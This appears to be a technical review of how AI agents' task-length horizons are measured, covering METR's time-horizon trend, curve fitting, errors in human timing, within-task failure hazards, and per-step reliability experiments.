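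To test which curve predicts best, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the rest. The curve with the common slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about 5 instead of 10. The wide gap for Opus 4.6 in the table above may therefore be due as much to the choice of curve as to the model.

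All these curves except the formula-free ones assume that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used a common slope but converted human time into difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, which was the same for every model. The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three minutes.

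A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but it needs a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's plot shows the two as equal steps because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted left-out tasks better than the common-slope logistic curve on all twelve scores they computed. Much of the gain came from six GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

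Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line must stay straight for longer tasks. If tasks of one to five days were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could let a model succeed across the whole range, and the plot would jump. METR's new, longer tasks make this possibility more relevant.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a very good record of ability on its task suite, even where the label "minutes of human time" is misleading.

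### What 80% success refers to

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which affects 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. Suppose that half of all tasks are as hard for an agent as tasks ten times shorter, and the other half are as hard as tasks ten times longer. Suppose also that the agent's success falls steeply with difficulty, with h = 60 minutes and b = 2. It solves 99% of the easier one-hour tasks and 1% of the harder ones, so its average at one hour is 50%. If every task were of average difficulty for its length, the agent would reach 80% at 30 minutes. On this mix of tasks, it reaches 80% only at about 5 minutes, where it solves nearly all the easier tasks and about 60% of the harder ones.

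Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls the first of these 80% horizons typical and the second marginal. Moss fitted METR's data with a model that gives every task its own difficulty and found that the two horizons differ by about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for predicting how often an agent will succeed at new tasks of a given length.

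Moss concluded that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates what models can do at 80% success by a factor of about ten. In the comments, Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks without working out which tasks are of average difficulty, so the variation between tasks is already in the data and flattens the curve. Moss accepted that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was marginal.

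Kwa seems to be right about the definition. A curve fitted to the average success at each length estimates the chance of success on a random task of that length, though the logistic shape may distort the estimate. The size of the gap is still in dispute. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also used the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Moss had used largely the same data and got a shorter 80% horizon than METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make tasks look more varied than they are.

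A user may also want the agent to succeed every time it attempts the same task. Merlet Echavarría (2026) finds that the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. Calculating this reduction from the logistic curve alone exaggerates it, because the calculation assumes that all tasks of one length are equally hard. To have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row, an agent needs an 84% chance on each independent run. For the agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.8, the curve reaches 84% at about 7.5 minutes, which is eight times shorter than its 50% horizon.

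Estimates from repeated runs can also be biased. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists five possible sources: runs that are not independent, tasks whose number of runs was not chosen at random, errors in human times, the removal of tasks because of their results, and the mix of tasks at each length. It also notes that METR's two public datasets share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

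### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each human time were exact, but the recorded times are uncertain. From tasks that several people completed, Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Researchers' guesses are somewhat less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite. The share is much higher among long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

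Random errors in the human times bias the horizons. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so they make the best models' 50% horizons look too long. The errors also mix up long and short tasks, which flattens the success curve and makes the 80% horizon too short. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. With METR's usual curve, this reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Barry thinks the reduction in the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which capped task times at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

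Leaving out failed human attempts biases the estimates in the other direction. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR discarded the times of the failed attempts. If someone works on a task for six hours and fails, that is some evidence that it takes more than six hours. If only the fastest or most skilled people finish, the average of the successful times is too short. Kwa defends the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but accepts that including the failures would raise the time estimates.

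ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included these attempts in an analysis published at the end of November, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in all the human times widened the margins of error on horizons by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is plausible because METR's contractors may be slower or faster than the workers a reader has in mind.

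The corrections for random noise and for failed attempts thus have opposite signs and, for the strongest models, similar sizes. They may not cancel exactly, and nobody has yet estimated both together. Readers could reasonably take a 12-hour horizon to mean somewhere between several hours and a day.

### What METR says a time horizon does not mean

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer attempts and look up fewer things. An agent with a 12-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every 12-hour task. METR's suite covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Kwa reports that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating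 a computer by sight.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed did not already know the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the system might need much less time. METR therefore rejects the conclusion that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could replace a person for a working day. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

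METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's prototypical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Human time is therefore closer to the length of a chain of dependent steps than to the total amount of work. But METR does not count these steps, and two tasks with the same human time may have very different numbers of them.

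A 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks people can safely delegate. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### The trend and the exact values

Most of the errors described so far affect horizons much more than doubling times. If METR's human times were all twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Similarly, an unusually easy set of one-hour tasks lengthens the horizons of many models at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

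Other data also show similar growth rates but different horizon lengths. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model to predict human times. Horizons doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), compared with 4.3 months in Moss's model of METR's data. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, three times METR's figure.

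Errors that grow with task length matter more, because they change the slope. Suppose METR's times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest. That would add one false doubling to the trend. There are nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes, so the true doubling time would be only about 9% longer. There are about six and a half between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the same error would make the true doubling time nearly a fifth longer. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this kind, which would have the opposite effect. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and horizons have grown faster than the plot shows.

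The evidence supports rapid exponential growth well, but the claim that growth has recently accelerated depends more on long tasks that few people have completed under timed conditions. Moss fitted four growth patterns to METR's results up to early 2026, including steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. All four fit about equally well, so the data don't show how growth will continue. The 50% time horizon would reach one month in September 2028 under steady exponential growth, or in November 2027 under the simplest accelerating pattern.

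## Whether the risk of failure changes within a task

A time horizon describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but not when an agent goes wrong within a task. An agent that fails half of its one-hour tasks may make most of its fatal mistakes in the first few minutes, when it chooses an approach. Alternatively, the risk of a fatal mistake may stay constant throughout the task, or rise as earlier results pile up. An agent that is still on track after an hour is safer to leave alone than it was at the start if the risk falls over time. If the risk rises, restarting from a checked intermediate result would help.

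Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, describes this risk with a survival curve and a hazard rate. The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that a run has not failed by time t. The hazard rate at time t is the rate at which runs that have lasted until then fail. If 900 of 1,000 runs have not failed after ten minutes, and 18 of these fail in the eleventh, the hazard rate is 2% per minute. Time here means human time, so "after ten minutes" means the point a person would reach in ten minutes.

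### A constant risk per minute

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the simplest answer in 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord suggests that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate. The argument has three premises:

1. A task consists of a series of subtasks, and a task that takes a person longer contains more of them.
2. The agent has to succeed at every subtask, because it does not recover from a failure.
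3. The chance of failing a subtask depends only on how long the subtask takes a person, whatever came before it.

Under these premises, the chances of getting through each stretch of work multiply. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one hour has a 25% chance of getting through two hours and a 12.5% chance of getting through three. Its success rate halves with each additional hour. The 50% horizon h is therefore also the agent's half-life, and the survival curve is the exponential S(t) = 2^(−t/h). Dividing the task differently doesn't change the risk, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row. This is also why an agent that can do an eight-hour task may fail a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks back to back.

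Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Horizon if h is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With METR's later doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

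Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates at the time were 59 minutes for the 50% horizon and 15 minutes for the 80% horizon, and the exponential curve predicts 19 minutes for the latter. The match is worse for later models. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but the ratios given earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much higher.

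Ord treated the fit as indirect evidence for the premises, especially the idea that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Some direct evidence for that idea comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which found that in software engineering runs, 40.4% of steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps right after a correct one. This clustering is compatible with a constant hazard rate, which concerns only the first fatal error, but does not confirm one. Some of the clustering may arise because wrong steps are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

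People did not seem to fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might average over people of different ability. In a footnote, Ord added that the agents' curves could have a similar problem if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

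### Curves with a falling risk

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis after the exponential. Its formula is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where the shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. If κ is 1, the curve is exponential and the hazard is constant. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. If κ is 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

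*Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failure falls during a task. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

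The curve's shape parameter had changed little as models improved. Most of the progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every point. Ord had noted in 2025 that such a change lengthens the horizons for all success rates equally, which matches METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which should mean a low shape parameter. However, its estimated shape parameter was similar to that of other agents. Ord thought noise might explain the discrepancy.

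The choice of curve has little effect on predictions near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The following predictions are for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 17 minutes | 33 seconds | 9% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
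| Logistic, b = 0.8 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds | 25% |

At four times the 50% horizon, the logistic curve predicts four times as many successes as the exponential. In this example, the Weibull curve with shape 0.6 gives a 99% horizon about a quarter as long as the logistic does. The gap depends on the fitted slopes, and Ord cites a case in which the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long. There isn't enough data to tell whether the Weibull or the logistic is right. Hamilton found that the logistic fit slightly better, while in Barry's research note for METR the two curves predicted left-out tasks about equally well. Ord thinks the Weibull is slightly more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

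Errors in the human times may also explain part of the apparent fall in risk, because they flatten the success curve and so lower the fitted Weibull shape. The Weibull horizons in Barry's note imply a shape of about 0.5 for Opus 4.6. An approximate and very uncertain correction for these errors raises it to about 0.66, roughly a third of the way to 1, which would mean a constant hazard.

### Why a mix of tasks looks like a falling risk

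Ord describes a larger problem in a footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are fairly safe, with a 10% chance that the agent fails in each hour, and the other half are risky, with a 50% chance. The risk stays constant within each task.

| Length of task | Success on safe tasks | Success on risky tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
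| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

Successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the safe group, which accounts for over 90% of them at four hours. As a result, the agent's hourly risk appears to fall by almost half when only the averages are considered. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, which can level off in old age because the frailest people have already died.

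In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao worked out how far this objection applies. A mix of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce any Weibull curve with a shape of at most 1, and any logistic curve with a slope b of at most 1. More generally, if all tasks share one within-task shape and differ only in their overall level of risk, that shape can be any value at or above the fitted one. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore only a lower bound on the within-task shape, and the risk within each task could fall, stay constant or rise. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

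A slope above 1 would be more informative because, under the same assumptions, it can occur only if the risk rises within tasks. But estimates of the slope vary too much to rely on. For GPT-5, METR's published 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.8, while Zhao's fit to METR's older data gives 1.1.

Ord's 2026 post does not revisit the footnote, and its conclusion about what happens inside a task does not follow from the fitted shapes. The Weibull curve can still be used for prediction despite this objection, because predicting how often an agent will complete new four-hour tasks of a similar kind requires only the average success rate, whatever produces it. The objection also does not show that the hazard is constant, which is only one of many possibilities.

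### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice gives some of the missing information. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed (pass^2) is 66% for safe tasks and 6% for risky ones, or 36% on average. This equals the success rate of a single run on four-hour tasks, because when the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to get through two hours twice as four hours once. That holds for each task, and therefore for any mix of them.

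One can therefore compare pass^2 at one length with single-run success at twice that length. If the risk rises within a task, an agent is more likely to fail in the second half of a four-hour task than in the first, so two successful runs of a two-hour task are more likely than one successful run of a four-hour task. If the risk falls, they are less likely.

Zhao turns this comparison into a formula. If w is the within-task shape, pass^2 on tasks of length t equals single-run success on tasks that are 2^(1/w) times as long. For a logistic curve with b = 0.8, pass^2 at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/w)). With a 50% horizon of one hour, this gives:

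| Within-task shape | Risk during the task | pass^2 on one-hour tasks | Length at which a single run has the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 2 hours |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 1 hour 25 minutes |

All three rows have the same single-run curve, so adding more tasks with one run each could not tell them apart. When each task is run repeatedly, more agreement between runs of the same task implies a higher shape parameter. Strong agreement means that tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty. Averaging over such tasks gives a flatter curve than those of the individual tasks, so the individual curves must be steep to produce the same average.

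Nguyen and Fithian found that runs in METR's data agree strongly. If the risk of failure stayed constant during a task, the time horizon for four successes in a row would be shorter than the horizon for one success by a factor of four, but it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this reduction corresponds to a within-task shape of about 1.6, which means the risk rises during the task.

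This reading requires several assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent, because a shared fault such as a server outage would give them the same outcome for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The mix of safe and risky tasks must also be the same at every length, because the comparison between lengths is invalid if long tasks are riskier per minute than short ones. Most importantly, the beginning of a long task must be as hard as the same steps would be on their own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

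METR's data don't include the same task at two different lengths, so we can't use them to check the assumption directly. It could easily be false. If a customer of the online shop lists ten orders instead of five, the agent may be more likely to mix up two of the first five because it has to find them in a longer list. Every lookup would then be riskier than in the shorter task, even though the later lookups are no riskier than the early ones.

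Final outcomes can't show whether the risk of failure rises within a task or longer tasks are harder from the start. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of their two-hour extensions. On the longer tasks, it may fail 10% of its runs in the first hour and a third of the remaining runs in the second. Or it may fail about 23% of the remaining runs in each hour, which also leaves 60%. The first explanation relies on the prefix assumption, that the start of a longer task is as risky as the same work in a shorter one. Zhao proves that if final outcomes are compatible with this assumption, no statistical method that uses only those outcomes can show that it is false. Outcomes would contradict the assumption if, for example, the agent did better on longer tasks. But if longer tasks just make the early steps harder, success falls faster with task length, which is still compatible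 with the assumption.

### The same steps inside a longer task

To test the assumption, a researcher must put the same steps in a short task and a long one, and record whether each run is still correct at the point where the short task ends. Zhao did this in four preregistered experiments. Each had a written plan and frozen analysis code before any results existed, though Zhao did not deposit the plans with an outside registry.

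The task was a chain of simple calculations. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplied its current number by the next entry in the first list and added the next entry in the second. The short version was the first half of the long version's steps. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each problem at each length. The first three experiments tested Qwen3-8B and the fourth tested gpt-oss-20b, both small open models from 2025. Neither model used tools.

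| Experiment | Model and settings | Steps in the short and long task | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
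| 4 | gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed in every experiment. In the first, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on these steps fell for 65 of the 100 problems, rose for 17 and stayed the same for 18.

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the first six steps of both versions. Most of the difference appeared on steps 19 to 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed on those steps when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed when it continued. For gpt-oss-20b, the difference began earlier relative to task length. Its failure rate on steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step task.

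A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires more answers. To separate these two effects, Zhao moved from the short task to the long one in three stages. The first added a sentence telling the model to give only the first half of the values, the second doubled the length of the lists, and the third removed the sentence and asked for every value. The table shows how much each change lowered accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points.

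| Change | Qwen3-8B (experiment 3) | gpt-oss-20b (experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence | −3.3 (a gain) | 3.3 |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Ask for every value and remove the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists had the largest effect on both models. They account for about half of the loss for gpt-oss-20b and more than the whole loss for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, while researchers usually study such losses at far greater prompt lengths. It is unclear why longer lists do harm. The right entry may be harder to find in a longer list, but the models also wrote more when the lists were longer, by about 40% for Qwen3-8B, and the extra writing could also cause mistakes.

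Asking for more values had little effect on Qwen3-8B but a clear one on gpt-oss-20b. Part of that effect arose because 69 of the 800 long runs produced no readable answer, but a loss of 8.2 points remained after all unreadable runs were excluded. Accuracy can also fall when the steps don't depend on each other. Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that Qwen3-8B needed neither the lists nor its earlier results. Its accuracy on the first 24 calculations was still 3.6 points lower when the task had 48 calculations instead of 24.

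Because Zhao recorded errors at each step, the same experiments can show whether the risk rises within a task of fixed length, without the prefix assumption. If the risk were constant or falling, the share of runs still correct at step 48 would be at least the square of the share still correct at step 24. For Qwen3-8B, it was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison between steps 96 and 48 showed a shortfall of 13 points. On this task, the risk therefore rose during the run, at least for some problems.

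When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's failure rate fell to that of an ordinary 24-step task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. The new task had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not show which of these changes helped. Restarting this way in practice also requires a correct intermediate result, which somebody or something has to check.

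An earlier benchmark, *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025), gives similar evidence. It tested language models on finding routes through mazes with locked doors. Success fell exponentially with the length of the route, as it would if the risk of failure per step were constant. But the models also failed more often on early steps when the whole route was longer, so the risk per step was not constant. An exponential curve is therefore weak evidence for Ord's third premise, since it can appear even when that premise is false.

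### METR's runs under the same method

Zhao also applied the comparison between single and double successes to data from METR's original suite and the enlarged one of January 2026, focusing on models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes (five in the older data and ten in the newer).

The analysis found no sign that risk falls during a task. Zhao repeated it with different selections and weightings of tasks, which produced more than 600 estimates across the models. None of them had a 95% interval entirely on the side of a falling risk. These estimates reuse the same runs, so they are far from 600 independent tests, and failing to find a falling risk does not prove there is none.

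For the strongest models, the risk of failure appears to rise within a task. The median within-task shape was about 2.6 in the older data and 1.9 in the newer. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1.9 (interval about 1.1 to 3.4). The intervals excluded a constant or falling risk for all five models in the older data and nine of ten in the newer. If the prefix assumption held for METR's tasks, these results would contradict Ord's revised conclusion.

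The result is less certain than these counts suggest. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten intervals in the newer data excluded a constant risk, and only three of the five in the older data did. This may be because the tasks METR timed differ in kind from those whose times it estimated, or because the times contain errors. Random errors in the human times would normally bias the estimate towards a falling risk, so they are unlikely to have caused the rising one.

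Runs that METR launched together might also agree in outcome because they shared infrastructure, which would exaggerate the shape. Zhao checked this by comparing only runs from different batches. All five models in the older data still showed a rising risk. In the newer data, only five models had enough such runs, and three of those showed it. A direct test found no extra agreement within batches, but it was unlikely to detect a small amount.

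The prefix assumption is a more basic problem, because it failed in the experiments in a way that makes the shape look too high. Zhao gave one estimator only the final outcomes of Qwen3-8B's runs, which are what METR's data would provide, and it returned a shape of 7.5. The same estimator returned 4.2 when applied to the checkpoints within the 48-step runs. The estimate from final outcomes was higher in all five such comparisons. The size of the gap is unreliable because the estimator is biased upwards in some simulations. But the same pattern appeared in only one of 240 trials when Zhao simulated data in which the prefix assumption held.

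Without the prefix assumption, the results from METR's data suggest only that, among tasks that are equally hard for their length, doubling the human time lowers success by more than a constant risk of failure would. This could happen because agents make more errors late in a task, or because long tasks are harder from the first minute.

### What final outcomes leave open

METR's data therefore don't show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant while an agent works. They don't support the claim that it falls. The evidence that it rises is somewhat stronger, but it depends on an assumption that failed in every test. Those tests used short calculations and small models without tools, so the assumption could still hold for METR's tasks. Zhao calls it an open question whether agent tasks that take people longer also give the agent longer or more demanding material at the start.

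Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its earliest cause. The median cause occurred 18% of the way through the run. If an agent had a constant hazard rate and failed half of its tasks, the median would be about 42%, so the risk of failure appears to start high and later fall.

But the 18% refers to the length of the run, which can be much longer than the task. If an agent makes its fatal mistake halfway through a twenty-step task and continues until step 55, the mistake comes 18% of the way through the run. The median would also be early under a constant hazard if the agents failed nearly all their tasks. With a 97% failure rate, it would be about 19%. The study can't rule this out because it sampled only failed runs.

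A better test would measure progress in steps of the task and include successful runs. Developers of benchmarks that already repeat their runs could do this with little extra work, if they built long tasks as extensions of short ones and recorded whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They would not need to run every problem at both lengths. Zhao repeatedly split the 100 problems of an experiment at random, using the short version of one half and the long version of the other. The difference was statistically significant in all 200 splits of the second experiment and in 76% of the splits of the third.

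## Success against the number of dependent steps

A researcher who builds a task from similar steps can measure its length by counting them, without timing anyone. The standard model of how success falls as steps are added has one parameter, the agent's reliability per step.

### The geometric law

Let r be the probability that an agent does a step correctly, given that it did all the earlier ones correctly. If r is the same at every step, the agent completes H steps without an error with probability r^H. This is Ord's half-life curve with steps in place of minutes. Setting r^H equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives H = ln(s)/ln(r).

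| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When the per-step success rate r is close to 1, an agent has even odds of finishing a task of about 0.69/(1 − r) steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) base an economic argument on this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the length of feasible tasks by ten. Improvements at low reliability add very little length. An agent that improves from 50% to 60% per step still fails most two-step tasks.

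### What the law assumes

The chance of getting H steps right always equals the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right after a correct step 1, and so on. The law also assumes that all these chances are equal. Huang and colleagues ran six models on tasks of mostly six segments, where each segment builds on the state the last one left. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. These figures agree with r^6 almost by construction, because the per-segment rate is a geometric mean of the rates at successive segments. They therefore don't test whether r is constant, but they do show how a gap of 14 points per segment grows into an about threefold gap in completing all six.

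Steps in one chain often differ in difficulty. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records. For each record the model had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code and recognise whether that code had already appeared. Over 20 runs it never got the counter wrong. Its error rate on the additions and on copying the codes stayed near 0.4% per step, but its error rate on recognising repeats rose from 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The later repeats were harder because a code can return after a long gap, such as 300 steps, only late in the run. The model missed repeats 5 or 40 steps apart no more often late in the run than early.

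Tasks and agents also differ in reliability, so a curve averaged over them falls more slowly than the law predicts, as it did for the earlier mix of safe and risky tasks.

Errors at different steps are sometimes close to independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined one type of carrying mistake that language models make in long additions. For some models, the pattern of mistakes matched independent errors with the same probability p at every place where that mistake was possible, so the chance of a correct sum was (1 − p)^n for n such places.

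The law also assumes that every error is final, but agents repair some of theirs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in agents' runs to see whether recovering from one helps with the next. Agents recovered by themselves from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. An agent that repairs half of its errors has in effect half the error rate, though a task can still fail after a repair if another error remains.

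Finally, evaluators have to decide what counts as a step. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares two ways of chaining 2 to 20 tool calls. In one, the model requests each call separately and reads the result. In the other, it writes a script that passes results from call to call, so a chain of 20 calls may take one model reply. The two methods differ most on the long chains. Per-step reliability measured with one scaffold therefore may not apply to another.

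### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail on long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. Their test, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, removes the need for planning and knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the experimenter names a word, and the model must look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The model has no tools, and in the main experiment it must answer without writing out any reasoning.

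That experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would not have reached that error rate until turn 69. Most models could do lookups alone or additions alone almost perfectly over long stretches. When models received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell quickly when they had to look up the numbers and also keep the total.

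Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But all these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose, and greater size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, they will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

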